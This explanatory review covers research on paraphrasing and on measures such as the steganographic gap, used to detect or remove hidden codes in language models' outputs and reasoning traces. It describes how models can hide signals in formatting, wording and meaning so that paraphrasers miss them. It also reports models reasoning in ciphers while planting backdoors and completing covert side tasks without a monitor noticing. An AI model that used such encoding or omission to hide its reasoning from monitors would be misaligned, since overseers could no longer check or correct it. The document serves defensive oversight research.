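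Some text is hard to reword even when the paraphraser has the question. In one story from the test, a girl lives in a town called NNOLMH. The six letters encoded a 30-bit message, and the paraphraser kept them because there was no reason to rename the town. Roger and Greenblatt therefore had a model rate how suspicious each answer looked, and counted suspicious answers as failures. The sender can run the same check first and send an honest answer whenever the coded one looks suspicious. With this precaution, the made-up names carried an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspicion and a small loss of quality.

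A paraphraser that catches most hidden messages can still let a lot of information through. Suppose the receiver and the paraphraser each recognize a hidden message of *n* bits with probability *q*, independently. The message arrives when the receiver recognizes it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is about *nq*(1 − *q*). For a 30-bit message and a recognition rate of 90%, the capacity is 2.7 bits per answer.

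A weak paraphraser may also be unable to tell which changes are safe. For example, the order of two function calls in a program could encode one bit, but checking whether they can be swapped safely requires understanding the whole program. The paraphraser might also flag a large prime number in cryptographic code as a possible message but be unable to produce another suitable prime. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing the main model for such choices, so that it takes primes from a standard library and illustrates ideas with their best-known examples. This leaves the paraphraser fewer free choices to deal with, but it also penalizes the model for original examples that are better than the well-known ones.

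### Quality, price and delay

In these tests, GPT-4 judged each answer by comparing it with one by an older model. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to everyday instructions by 8%. On math problems, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models. Roger and Greenblatt expect little loss in fields such as programming, medicine and law, where a large model is mainly useful for its insights, and more in poetry or editing, where the wording matters most.

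The math result is less reassuring than it looks, because the judge scored how good the reasoning appeared and ignored whether the final answer was correct. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to find the probability of drawing a king and then a heart. It multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20. The paraphraser silently corrects the product to 1/208, which is still wrong (the right answer is 1/52). Someone who read only the paraphrase would not know what the model had answered. An overseer measuring how often the model makes mistakes therefore needs the original.

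Price is a minor obstacle. In October 2023, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's output added about 5% to the cost, and the share can now be lower. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that large model at $40 per million tokens of output. Its *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists a small model at $0.10 per million tokens it reads and $0.50 per million it writes, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. If the paraphrase is as long as the original, rewording a million tokens costs $0.60, or 1.5% of what it cost to write them. However, the small model may introduce mistakes when it rewords the large one's work, so a more expensive paraphraser may be needed.

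Delay was a larger problem. GPT-3.5 was only about twice as fast as GPT-4 in 2023, so using it to paraphrase a finished GPT-4 answer made the user wait about 50% longer. A developer could shorten the wait by paraphrasing each paragraph while the main model writes the next. But the paraphraser would then not have the whole text, which makes it harder to keep terms consistent or detect a pattern that runs across paragraphs.

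### Six signals in loan summaries

Roger and Greenblatt's results are averages over answers and don't show which aspect of a text carried the surviving bits. Anwar and colleagues tested this directly, using two signals in formatting, two in wording and two in meaning.

The researchers used a fictional loan office in which a model reads an application, writes a summary, and later uses only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. They constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, always determines the "correct" decision, while the finances indicate it only about 70% of the time. They then trained the model to encode the nationality, a single bit, in its summaries without stating it, and to read the code when making its decisions. Before paraphrasing, the model decided correctly in every case.

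The paraphraser was the same model before this training, given one of two instructions. The mild instruction, taken from a prompt Fabien Roger had written for mathematical reasoning, was to keep every detail and standardize the style. The aggressive instruction was to change the vocabulary, the sentence boundaries and, where possible, the order, and it included a warning that any feature of the text's form could hide a message. In the aggressive rewrites, 68% to 84% of neighboring word pairs were new, compared with 27% to 54% in the mild ones.

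The table shows how often the model still decided correctly after paraphrasing, where 50% is no better than guessing. The last two columns give the share of summaries whose content the paraphraser damaged, according to an AI judge that compared 100 pairs of texts for each signal and paraphraser.

| Signal | Correct after mild rewrite | Correct after aggressive rewrite | Damaged by mild rewrite | Damaged by aggressive rewrite |
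|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting: capital letters in headings | 100% | 61% | 2% | 12% |
| Formatting: style of lists | 96% | 74% | 4% | 12% |
| Wording: choice between two synonyms | 84% | 38% | 5% | 24% |
| Wording: active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 0% | 16% |
| Meaning: which concerns the summary raises | 100% | 95% | 3% | 19% |
| Meaning: favorable or unfavorable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 6% | 14% |

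The mild paraphraser removed only the signal encoded in the choice between active and passive voice and left the other five largely readable. The aggressive paraphraser weakened all four signals encoded in formatting and wording but left the two encoded in meaning almost intact.

Roger and Greenblatt's formula converts these accuracies to bits. For a one-bit message it reduces to *C* = 1 − *H*(*f*), where *H* is the function used earlier for the dog sentence. If errors are equally common for both nationalities, an accuracy of 95% corresponds to 0.71 bits, 74% to 0.17 bits and 61% to less than 0.04 bits. So the aggressive paraphraser removed most of the information in the formatting, even though the accuracy for list style still looks high.

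The 38% for synonyms means that the model was wrong more often than right. A receiver that noticed could reverse its decisions and be right 62% of the time, so the paraphraser had not removed all of the hidden information. The model had learned the code only from original summaries. Since the models that Dineen and colleagues studied learned to communicate through a paraphraser, a receiver trained on paraphrased summaries might do better here too.

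The formatting results show that a language model can do a simple task poorly. The mild paraphraser left the headings in lowercase every time, or at least often enough that the signal never failed. A short program that gives all headings the same capitalization and all lists the same style would remove both formatting signals completely, without changing any words. It makes sense to run such a program first and leave only the wording to the paraphraser.

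Neither approach helps remove signals carried by meaning. One of the two meaning signals was a set of concerns that nothing in the application supported, such as doubts about a credit history that the form never asked for. Someone would need the application to recognize and delete these. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that meaning signals survived ordinary rewriting better than keywords did across four open-weight models. In a narrower test on three of those models, a paraphraser told what to look for removed most of the meaning signals, but an overseer who doesn't know what to look for can't give that instruction.

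Anwar and colleagues note several limits to their experiment. They trained the model on examples of the codes, but codes that a model develops by itself may be noisier and easier to disrupt. They tested only one artificial task, which involved loan summaries. A loan summary offers more ways to hide a signal in meaning than a mathematical solution does, though the choice of which mathematical approach to try first could still carry a signal. Each code worked alone and had one purpose, while a real model might combine several codes. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail against codes that arise in ordinary training.

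### How the aggressive rewrite changed decisions

The AI judge found damage in 16% of the aggressive rewrites overall and 3% of the mild ones. Many of the errors involved numbers, as when the annual expenses became monthly ones. In another summary, a shortfall of $11,457 became "more than $11,000". The paraphraser also changed "12 years" to "a decade and a half", dropped most of one summary's section on the applicant's job, and added claims that weren't in the originals.

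To find out whether such errors matter, the researchers tested 2,000 summaries containing no code on a model that had learned to decide from ordinary summaries. With no code to remove, any change in its decisions had to come from changes to the content. After the aggressive rewrite, the model's accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but it granted more loans. It rejected 59% of the applicants who should have been turned down, compared with 67% before the rewrite. It accepted 74% of those who should have received a loan, up from 71%, a difference small enough to be chance.

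Anwar and colleagues attribute the shift to vague language. The reasons for rejecting an applicant are often exact figures, such as expenses that exceed income, and a loose rewrite makes them less precise. The same could happen in other kinds of oversight. If a monitor reads a paraphrased report of an AI agent's actions, vaguer wording may make a harmful action look harmless, and the average quality score would barely change.

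Telling a model to edit lightly doesn't prevent this kind of damage either. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) found that language models significantly changed the meaning of human essays even when asked only to correct grammar.

### Measuring damage to content

The language model that judged 16% of the rewrites to be damaged had also written them, so it may have missed some of its own errors. AI judges are also worse at catching a change in meaning when the rest of the passage has been reworded. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested four judges on passages in which one edit had altered the meaning, for example by turning "often" into "always". Each judge saw the edit both by itself and within a broader rewrite. The judges wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often in the broader rewrite. An overseer would be using AI judges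 on broad rewrites, since a paraphraser changes nearly every sentence.

Giving the judges a checklist of things to compare cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points. Three of the four judges then approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth, Gemma, still approved 19 of 80. Anwar and colleagues' judge also had a checklist, which covered financial figures, personal details, additions and omissions, so its results are probably better than if it had only been asked for a verdict.

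Simple programs can catch some errors that a judge misses. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes checks on 91,953 rewritten abstracts. One program compared numerical summaries of the meaning of each original and its rewrite. Others compared their lengths and counted how many of the original's numbers and capitalized terms reappeared. The rewrites stayed close to the originals in overall meaning, but some numbers and names disappeared, more with some models than with others. An overseer who measured only similarity of meaning would have missed these losses. Two people also read 80 of the rewrites without knowing which model had written them.

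Counting missing content worked better as a test of older models than of newer ones. According to *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), deletions made up 70% to 73% of the damage that GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano did to documents over repeated edits, but only 22% to 27% for two Claude 4.6 models. The rest was content the models changed incorrectly. The loan summary with monthly expenses would pass a count of numbers because the figure did not change. To catch the error, a program or judge has to compare each number along with its unit and what it refers to.

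The measured rate of damage also depends on which kinds of damage the audit checks for. *CHASE* (2026), a study of how web content changes when writers compete for search rankings, used one company's model to audit 3,472 rewrites by another company's model. The auditing model passed 93% of them and found unsupported facts in 3.4%. But the system had already accepted these rewrites, and the audit looked only for added facts and for missing citations or quotations. Its figures can't be compared directly with the 16% for loan summaries, and neither predicts how a paraphraser will do on medical advice or computer code.

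### A procedure for accepting a paraphraser

A drop in the receiver's accuracy can mean that the paraphraser removed the hidden signal, or that it damaged the content the receiver also needs. For this reason an overseer should test the two separately, on the kind of text that the system will write in practice:

1. Set limits in advance for how many hidden bits may get through and how many texts may suffer damage. A single bit settled the loan decisions, so a low rate per kilobyte isn't always low enough.
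2. Plant at least one signal of each type (formatting, wording and meaning) using random messages. Check that a receiver can read them before the rewrite. If it can't, any paraphraser will seem to work.
3. Paraphrase the texts, let the receiver practice on some of them, and test it on the others. Report each signal by itself. Averaged over all six signals in the loan test, accuracy after the aggressive rewrite was 70%, which hides the fact that one of them got through every time.
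4. Paraphrase honest texts that contain no planted signal, and look for damage. Use a program for numbers, units and names, a different model with a checklist for everything else, and human readers for a sample.
5. Have a person or model use the honest texts for their real purpose before and after the rewrite. Count errors in each direction, such as loans wrongly granted and loans wrongly refused.
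6. Repeat the test when the main model, the paraphraser or the type of text changes.

The fourth step needs a large sample. If a check of 100 rewrites finds no damage, the true damage rate could still be as high as 3%, because a paraphraser that damages 3% of texts has about a one in twenty chance of damaging none of the 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 rewrites with no damage.

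An overseer using this procedure to keep nationality out of the loan decisions would reject both paraphrasers. The mild one leaves too many signals readable, and the aggressive one makes bad loans more likely while still letting through signals carried by meaning. More forceful instructions would probably increase the damage without removing those signals. The overseer could instead restrict what the model can write, for example by replacing the summary with a form that has fixed fields for income, expenses and years of employment, and checking each entry against the application.

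## Testing whether a model's reasoning depends on its exact wording

Monitoring a reasoning trace relies on the words meaning the same thing to the model as they do to a reader. Paraphrasing the trace can test this. If the model reasons just as well with the reworded trace, the exact wording probably contributed little. If it reasons worse, the original wording may have carried steps that a reader couldn't see, or the paraphraser may have damaged the visible steps.

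### The paraphrase-and-distill test

The most direct test would be to reword a trace while the model is still writing it, but interrupting a model can lower its accuracy even when nobody changes a word. In 2025 Fabien Roger of Anthropic trained models on finished traces instead. His method, which Anwar and colleagues call paraphrase-and-distill, looks for codes that a model developed during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards it for correct answers. It requires the *base model*, the version from before that stage:

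1. Collect traces in which the fully trained model reached the right answer.
2. Have another model paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of the base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies new problems and compare their accuracy.

Each copy writes its own traces in the last step, and nobody rewords them. If the original wording contained a useful code that the paraphraser removed, only the copy trained on the originals could have learned that code, so that copy should score higher.

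Roger took 10,000 math traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to paraphrase them in a standardized style. He excluded the roughly 10% of traces whose paraphrases were more than 25% longer or shorter than the originals. On 1,500 samples from MATH, a collection of competition problems, the copy trained on original traces and the copy trained on paraphrases differed in accuracy by only about 1.4 percentage points. Four weaker base models scored much lower, but their accuracy also depended little on which traces they had learned from.

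The paraphrases contained errors. In one trace, Claude correctly calculated that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then paused to double-check. The paraphraser changed the pause to "This is wrong." It also changed the sine of 30° from exactly one half to "about" one half. Errors like these could explain some or all of the small gap, even if the original reasoning contained no hidden code.

Roger also ran several controls:

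- **No reasoning.** A copy that learned to answer without a trace did poorly, so the traces matter on these problems.
- **Filler.** A model may benefit from a long trace simply because each extra token gives it more computation. To check this, Roger trained a copy to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It did no better than answering directly.
- **Missing words.** Deleting 5% of the words at random before training lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. A fragile code in the original wording should have made the originals more sensitive to this than the paraphrases, but the loss was about the same for both. Roger considers this result ambiguous, because base models have trouble learning from badly damaged text in any case.
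- **Paraphrasing in pieces.** Paraphrasing each trace in several chunks, with slightly different instructions, gave somewhat worse results. The style of these paraphrases was less consistent, and Roger had not removed the ones with the wrong length, so the comparison isn't exact.

### A bound on what a code could contribute

A small gap doesn't rule out a code, since paraphrasing may remove only part of it. If a code adds *E* percentage points of accuracy and paraphrasing destroys a share *q* of that benefit, the gap between the two copies is *qE*. Roger looked at the paraphrases and judged that *q* was very likely at least 20%, which would make *E* at most five times the gap, or 5 × 1.4 = 7 points. Traces as a whole add more than 50 points, so most of their benefit must then come from something that survives rewording. Roger said he would be very concerned about a gap of 5 points in a future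 model, because a code could then contribute up to 25.

This bound is rough. If both copies solve about 80% of the problems, the difference between two independent sets of 1,500 answers has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be over 4 points and the bound about 21. The value of *q* is also a judgment, and it applies only to codes in formatting and wording. For a code in the meaning of the text, *q* could be close to zero, in which case the gap sets no useful limit on *E*. Roger acknowledges that paraphrasing wouldn't remove such a code, though he guesses that models of the time used both kinds equally little.

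A paraphraser can also preserve a code by translating it consistently. Suppose a model writes a numbered list whenever an equation should come next, and a bulleted list otherwise. If the paraphraser always swaps the two kinds of list, the paraphrased traces still contain the code, with its symbols reversed, and the base model can learn it. The paraphraser removes the code only if it always uses one kind of list or chooses at random. Roger saw a lot of standardization and some random variation in his paraphrases, but he agreed that nobody knows how close the paraphrasing came to removing every such pattern.

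Even an exact value of *E* would not show how much hidden reasoning a model can do. Roger notes that a small part of the visible reasoning may produce most of the 50-point benefit. A code that adds only a few points on math problems might still let a model plan something the overseer would want to know about.

### Results in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic repeated Roger's test in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (2026). A system card is a report on abilities and safety tests that Anthropic publishes with each major model.

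| Model | Traces | Paraphraser | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early version | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, new instructions | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, new instructions | Internal math benchmark |

In all three cards, Anthropic describes the accuracy of the two copies as "very similar" and shows the values in charts. It concludes that most of the information the model uses on math tasks is "very likely" human-understandable for Opus 4.5, and "likely" so for the other two. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has only 30 problems a year, and each copy answered every problem 16 times, giving 480 answers per copy. At an accuracy of 80%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 5 points, so these results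 can't rule out a gap large enough to worry Roger.

Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4, with the new instructions, repeats large chunks of the original less often than the old paraphraser did. The older results, including the one for Opus 4.5, are therefore weaker evidence, because a chunk that the paraphraser copies keeps any information contained in its wording.

All the tests used model versions from before the end of training, since repeating them on the final model would have been expensive. Anthropic expects encoded reasoning to emerge gradually if it emerges at all, and it collected the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview traces after most of the reinforcement learning was over. The tests would miss a code that appeared suddenly near the end of training.

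Training can also affect how a model words its traces. If the reward depends on what a trace contains, the model may learn to hide thoughts that are penalized. Anthropic reports that it did not reward or penalize the content of traces during Opus 4.5's reinforcement learning. For Opus 4.6, a technical error let the content of the trace affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly late in training. Both models also learned from reasoning that earlier models had written, so habits of wording could pass from one model to the next.

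As of April 2026, Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had published tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning, according to Anwar and colleagues. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no section on encoded reasoning, but it covers two tests of whether the model can complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing.

### Two readings of either result

Anwar and colleagues object that neither result of paraphrase-and-distill settles the question. If the two copies perform equally well, the model may have had no code, the code may have survived paraphrasing so that both copies learned it, or the base model may have been unable to learn it from a few thousand examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases performs worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code that mattered, removed ordinary reasoning steps, or produced a style that is harder for the base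 model to learn.

The easiest explanation to check is that neither copy learned the code. If the original model owed much of its accuracy to a code that the base model couldn't learn, the copy trained on the original traces should do much worse than the original model. Anthropic found only a small drop for Opus 4.5, so an important but unlearned code is unlikely, at least on these math problems. The drop may have a simpler cause, since the training examples left out everything in the model's replies except the final answers.

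The possibility that the code survived is more serious. In the loan-summary experiment, a mild paraphraser adapted from Roger's removed only one of six planted signals. An overseer might start by believing there is a 10% chance that a model relies on a code. If the paraphraser would remove one such code in six, finding no gap lowers that probability only to 8.5%, even if the test always detects a removed code and never raises a false alarm. With a paraphraser that removes four in six, it falls to 3.6%. The six signals aren't a random sample of what a model might invent, so these numbers only illustrate how much the test's value depends on the paraphraser. Anthropic's newer paraphraser probably does better than the mild one, but the system cards don't include a test of it on a known code. Planting one in some of the traces and checking that a gap appears would make a result of no gap much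 more convincing.

Roger had raised several of these problems. He asked for common formatting because he worried about unfamiliar style. He also pointed out that a code might help a model discover good solutions during reinforcement learning and then become unnecessary. A copy trained on the paraphrased solutions would get the benefit without the code. High accuracy would still show that the model can perform well without the code.

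Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the paraphraser, might also recognize a code and preserve it because it is closely related to the model under test. Roger thought this very unlikely but wanted to see results with other paraphrasers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, was hard to use because it usually refused to paraphrase such long texts.

Ordinary math problems may also give a model little reason to develop a code. All of Roger's traces came from runs where Claude had plenty of room to think. Some people had expected models to pack hidden reasoning into their traces even under mild length limits, because English stores information inefficiently. Roger believes his results mostly rule that out, but he agrees that the test should also use traces written under tight limits.

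### The steganographic gap as an alternative

As an alternative, Anwar and colleagues propose measuring the steganographic gap, with the model that wrote the trace as the receiver and a trusted model that doesn't know its code as the sentinel. Each answers a set of questions immediately, with and without the trace. Let *U*(*X*) be a model's accuracy given only the question *X*, and *U*(*X*, *Z*) its accuracy when it also has the trace *Z*. The benefit it gets from the trace is

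*I* = *U*(*X*, *Z*) − *U*(*X*),

and the steganographic gap is

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel).

Dividing Δ by the receiver's benefit gives the normalized gap,

1 − *I*(sentinel) / *I*(receiver),

which is the share of the trace's usable information that only the receiver can use.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model tracks a coin through a series of flips. They trained one model to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails, a second to use only "Sun" and "Moon", and a third to do the task without a code. Traces in the four-word code raised the first model's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the second model's by 37. With the second model as the sentinel, the normalized gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52 ≈ 0.29. With the third model as the sentinel, it was 0.92.

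The number of code words the sentinel doesn't know doesn't determine the gap. The sentinel was missing two code words in the comparison that gave a gap of 0.29. It was also missing two when the model without a code served as sentinel and read the two-word model's traces, but that gap was 0.70. Nobody could have calculated this difference from the codebooks, which is a good reason to measure what the sentinel can use.

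This approach can detect signals that paraphrasing leaves intact. In the loan experiment, the gap was between 27 and 52 percentage points for all six signals, including the two carried by meaning. The highest value was misleading, however, because a poor sentinel makes a text look more secretive than it is. The summaries with that signal were longer and more hedged than those the sentinel had learned from, and the sentinel approved every loan regardless of the finances. When Anwar and colleagues asked it to paraphrase each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which helped correct the measurement.

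A weak sentinel can also produce a gap below zero, because a model that can't solve a problem alone may gain more from a readable trace than a stronger model does. Testing sentinels of varying ability helps distinguish a code from a difference in skill.

The gap also depends on the question the two models have to answer. Anwar and colleagues enciphered traces with Rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet and leaves digits alone. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to find the answer to a math problem, because the sentinel could still read the numbers. But when the task was to tell whether the trace contained a remark such as "I am in evaluation mode", the gap grew sharply as more words were enciphered. Anthropic's tests use only math answers. Paraphrase-and-distill could therefore miss a code that carried a model's reasoning about being tested,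 since removing that code might not change the math answers.

An overseer therefore has to know what to ask about. The method will also miss a hidden message that affects behavior only after the audit. And a model that knows about the audit could ignore its own code to close the gap. Anwar and colleagues think this would be difficult, because ignoring the trace altogether would look suspicious, and matching the sentinel requires knowing how good the sentinel is.

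### Training a paraphraser to translate a code

A paraphraser can close the gap either by destroying the information the receiver uses or by making it available to the sentinel. The second is much better for an overseer, who learns what the model was thinking instead of only preventing it from using the thought.

Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to paraphrase traces written in the four-word coin code. They rewarded it when the rewritten trace had a small normalized gap and penalized it when the rewrite changed the receiver's answer. Scrambling the trace would have earned it little reward, because the receiver's answers would have changed. The trained paraphraser greatly increased the sentinel's benefit, left the receiver's benefit intact and nearly eliminated the gap. Another copy helped the sentinel much less when it was trained with rewards for the task and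 for preserving answers, but not for reducing the gap.

This worked on a toy problem with four code words and a right answer for every question. To train such a paraphraser for a real model, a developer would need a receiver that uses the model's code during training and questions that bring out the hidden information. If the model hides its ability to read the code, the measured gap is small from the start and the paraphraser has nothing to learn from. Anwar and colleagues also warn that a malicious developer could reverse the reward and train a model to write traces that a monitor can't use.

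Anwar and colleagues also shrank the gap by making the sentinel think longer about traces in the two-word code. With the extra time, it worked out more often that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails. An overseer may therefore not need a special paraphraser for a simple code if the monitor has enough time to study the trace.

### The paraphrasability score

Retraining a large model twice is expensive. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose a measure that requires no retraining. They let a model write a trace and an answer, have another model paraphrase the trace, and ask how probable the same answer is after the paraphrase. If *p* is the answer's probability with the original trace and *p′* its probability with the paraphrase, the *paraphrasability* score is

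(log *p′* − log *p*) / −(log *p′* + log *p*).

A score near 0 means that paraphrasing made little difference. The score approaches −1 as the answer becomes impossible after paraphrasing. A fall in probability from 90% to 50% gives −0.74, but a fall from 99% to 90% gives a worse score, −0.83, although the model is still very likely to give the same answer. The score depends on the relative change in the logarithm of the probability, so it can exaggerate small losses when a model starts out almost certain. Liu and colleagues compare a model's scores with those of an earlier version on the same problems, which makes more sense than reading one score by itself.

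Two related scores help explain a low one. *Necessity* measures how much less probable the answer becomes without any trace. *Substantivity* measures the same drop when a trace about an unrelated problem replaces the original. If a model reasons in coded language, it needs its own trace and does worse when that trace is reworded. If it uses the trace only as extra computing time, neither rewording the trace nor substituting an unrelated one of the same length should matter much. If it knew the answer before writing the trace, it doesn't need the trace.

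To check the scores, Liu and colleagues trained copies of a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, to have each of these problems. They trained one copy on three kinds of puzzle, such as counting business days between two dates, to write its reasoning with a fixed codebook that replaced numbers and key terms with other words. As training went on, this copy's paraphrasability fell relative to the starting model, as expected. Two different paraphrasers gave similar results.

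The signal was strongest early in training, though, and tended to fade later, perhaps partly because the researchers had trouble teaching the code without making the model less accurate. A developer who tests only the finished model could miss a code that would have been easier to detect halfway through, so Liu and colleagues recommend checking repeatedly during training.

The score has the same weakness as paraphrase-and-distill. If the paraphraser drops a number that the model needs, the score falls even though there is no code, and if a code is carried by the meaning rather than the wording, the score may not change. A paraphrase may also confuse the model just because the style is unfamiliar. The planted code was obviously strange, so the experiment doesn't show how well the score would detect a code inside an ordinary-looking explanation. The score is probably most useful as a quick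 check to help a developer decide when to run a slower test.

### How well models learn to encode their reasoning

Models can start to disguise their reasoning without anyone teaching them a code. Anwar and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Skaf and colleagues in which a filter banned certain words and symbols from a model's traces. The model began to use look-alike Unicode characters, wrote "times" instead of the multiplication sign, and shortened "Same/Different" to "S/D". It also used such substitutes on examples it had not trained on. A person can read these substitutes easily, so they would get past a simple filter but not an attentive monitor.

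With further training, a model's code can become harder for other models to use. In another 2025 experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to decide on loans from its own summaries. The model first conveyed the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, which an untrained model could also use. After much more training, it switched to a code that helped it more than it helped the untrained model. When Anwar and colleagues trained a model on a similar task, it reached only the earlier stage, where the trained model and an untrained one both made about 88% of the loan decisions correctly from its summaries.

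Anwar and colleagues deliberately trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to reason in a cipher while planting a backdoor in a program. After 2,000 to 6,000 examples, it could recover the backdoor's secret trigger from its own traces better than other models, and its advantage grew with the number of examples. GPT-4.1 without this training read these traces better than the newer GPT-5 did. This may be because it shares habits with the model that wrote them, or because GPT-5 is less likely to help with such a task. If shared habits are the reason, Roger's concern about paraphrasing a model's traces with a closely related model deserves more attention than he gave it.

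Reasoning in code is still much harder for models than using a few substitute words. Two 2025 studies (Zolkowski and colleagues; Guo, Sleight and Roger) found that models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the text became longer or more complex. Schulz and colleagues' results on hidden messages and hidden reasoning fit this pattern. Some reasoning traces that people can't follow may not contain a code. OpenAI's o3 produced odd strings of words in its reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear whether these were an attempt to encode something or a harmless side effect of training.

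Recent models have improved more clearly at leaving things out of their reasoning. In one test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. Mythos Preview could sometimes finish the side task while mentioning only the ordinary one in its reasoning trace, and paraphrasing can't reveal a plan that the model never wrote down. Mythos Preview avoided detection by a stronger monitor in about 4% to 5% of attempts, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore cautions that the model may not always write down what a monitor needs to know, even if it probably doesn't encode its reasoning. The company ranks a later model, Mythos 5.1, among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in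 its reasoning traces, which Anthropic calls extended thinking.

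## Rewriting reasoning traces during training and monitoring

A developer can paraphrase each part of a model's reasoning trace as it is produced, so that the model continues from the rewritten version. The developer can do this throughout training or only after deployment. Alternatively, the model can keep working from its own words while a monitor or a user gets a rewritten or summarized copy. Rewriting what the model reads can break a hidden code, but rewriting the copy leaves the code working and changes only how easily someone can check the trace.

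### Training through a paraphraser

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, explains how the paraphraser could help an overseer. A safety case is a developer's reasoned argument that its AI system probably won't cause a catastrophe. In Schulz's version, the developer shows that the model can't do something dangerous, such as copying itself off the company's servers, without reasoning in writing, and that a monitor would catch any written reasoning about it. Encoded reasoning undermines this argument because the monitor can't read it.

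Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for correct answers, which does little to keep its traces readable. The language may drift, especially if the developer also rewards shorter traces. A frozen paraphraser, one that isn't trained along with the model, counteracts this drift. If the model starts using a private shorthand, the paraphraser garbles it and the model gets more answers wrong, so training favors language the paraphraser can reword accurately. The paraphraser may also scramble a code hidden in ordinary sentences.

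However, training also favors codes that survive rewriting. Suppose a code raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when it survives a rewrite, and it survives one time in five. On average it adds 2 points, so training reinforces it, and a variant that survives twice as often adds 4. But if scrambled codes mislead the model and each failure lowers accuracy by 3 points, the average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4 points, and training discourages the code.

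Schulz cites a 2024 experiment in which Mathew and colleagues trained two models against a paraphraser meant to stop them from exchanging hidden messages. With enough training, the models exchanged them anyway. In work by Dineen and colleagues, pairs of models also learned to communicate through a paraphraser. An ordinary reasoning model isn't directly rewarded for secrecy, so it may find such a code much more slowly or not at all.

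A design that Schulz credits to Daniel Kokotajlo divides the work between two models. The "mind" reads the question and writes a trace, a frozen paraphraser writes several versions of it, and the "mask" reads the question and one of these versions and writes the answer. When one model writes both the trace and the answer, training it not to mention cheating in its answers can also stop it from mentioning cheating in its traces, even if it still cheats. Using two models prevents answer training from affecting the traces through shared parameters. But the mind and the mask are trained together, so they could still develop a code that most of the paraphrases preserve.

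### Adding or changing the paraphraser after training

Schulz suggests training the model without a paraphraser and adding one at deployment, to keep the model from adapting to it. If the model performs as well with the paraphraser as without it, that is some evidence that it doesn't rely on a code. If training without a paraphraser does produce a code, the developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one, hoping the second will disrupt a code that survives the first.

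The two paraphrasers need to change different features of the text. Two models from different companies may both keep sentences in their original order, so a code hidden in that order would survive both. A paraphraser that rearranges sentences would break it. Every faithful paraphraser preserves meaning, so none would remove a code carried by the meaning itself.

Interruptions may also disrupt the reasoning of a model that has never worked with a paraphraser. In an exploratory experiment, Roger asked a model to split its reasoning into marked blocks but paraphrased none of them, and its accuracy on MATH fell by 7 points. That drop is five times the gap Roger found with paraphrase-and-distill, so it could easily hide the effect of removing a code. The proper comparison is between the same model with its blocks rewritten and with them left unchanged. For example, if accuracy were 80% normally,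 73% with blocks and 71% with rewritten blocks, the rewriting would account for only 2 of the 9 lost points.

Roger suggested first training a model on traces already divided into blocks, so that it learns the format, and only then paraphrasing its blocks as it works. Training on paraphrased blocks would also teach it the style, but the model might then learn a paraphrased version of the code.

When a paraphraser rewrites reasoning one block at a time, the model can still write a coded step and use it later in the same block, before the paraphraser sees it. Shorter blocks limit this, but they interrupt the model more often and give the paraphraser less context. The delay from paraphrasing is also harder to avoid than with finished answers, because the model can't start the next block until it has the rewritten version of the last one.

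Errors also accumulate over a trace. In the loan test, the mild paraphraser damaged the content in 3% of its rewrites. At that rate, a trace of 50 rewritten blocks has a 78% chance of containing at least one error, if the errors are independent. The model may catch some of them when it checks its work, but it may also build on them.

### Whether models notice the edits

A model that notices changes to its reasoning might infer that someone is testing it and behave differently. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open models from different developers. They edited a random half of the traces and asked the models which ones had changed. In early trials with no warning about possible edits, the models did no better than guessing. With a warning, most results were only modestly above 50%, and many were not clearly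 different from chance.

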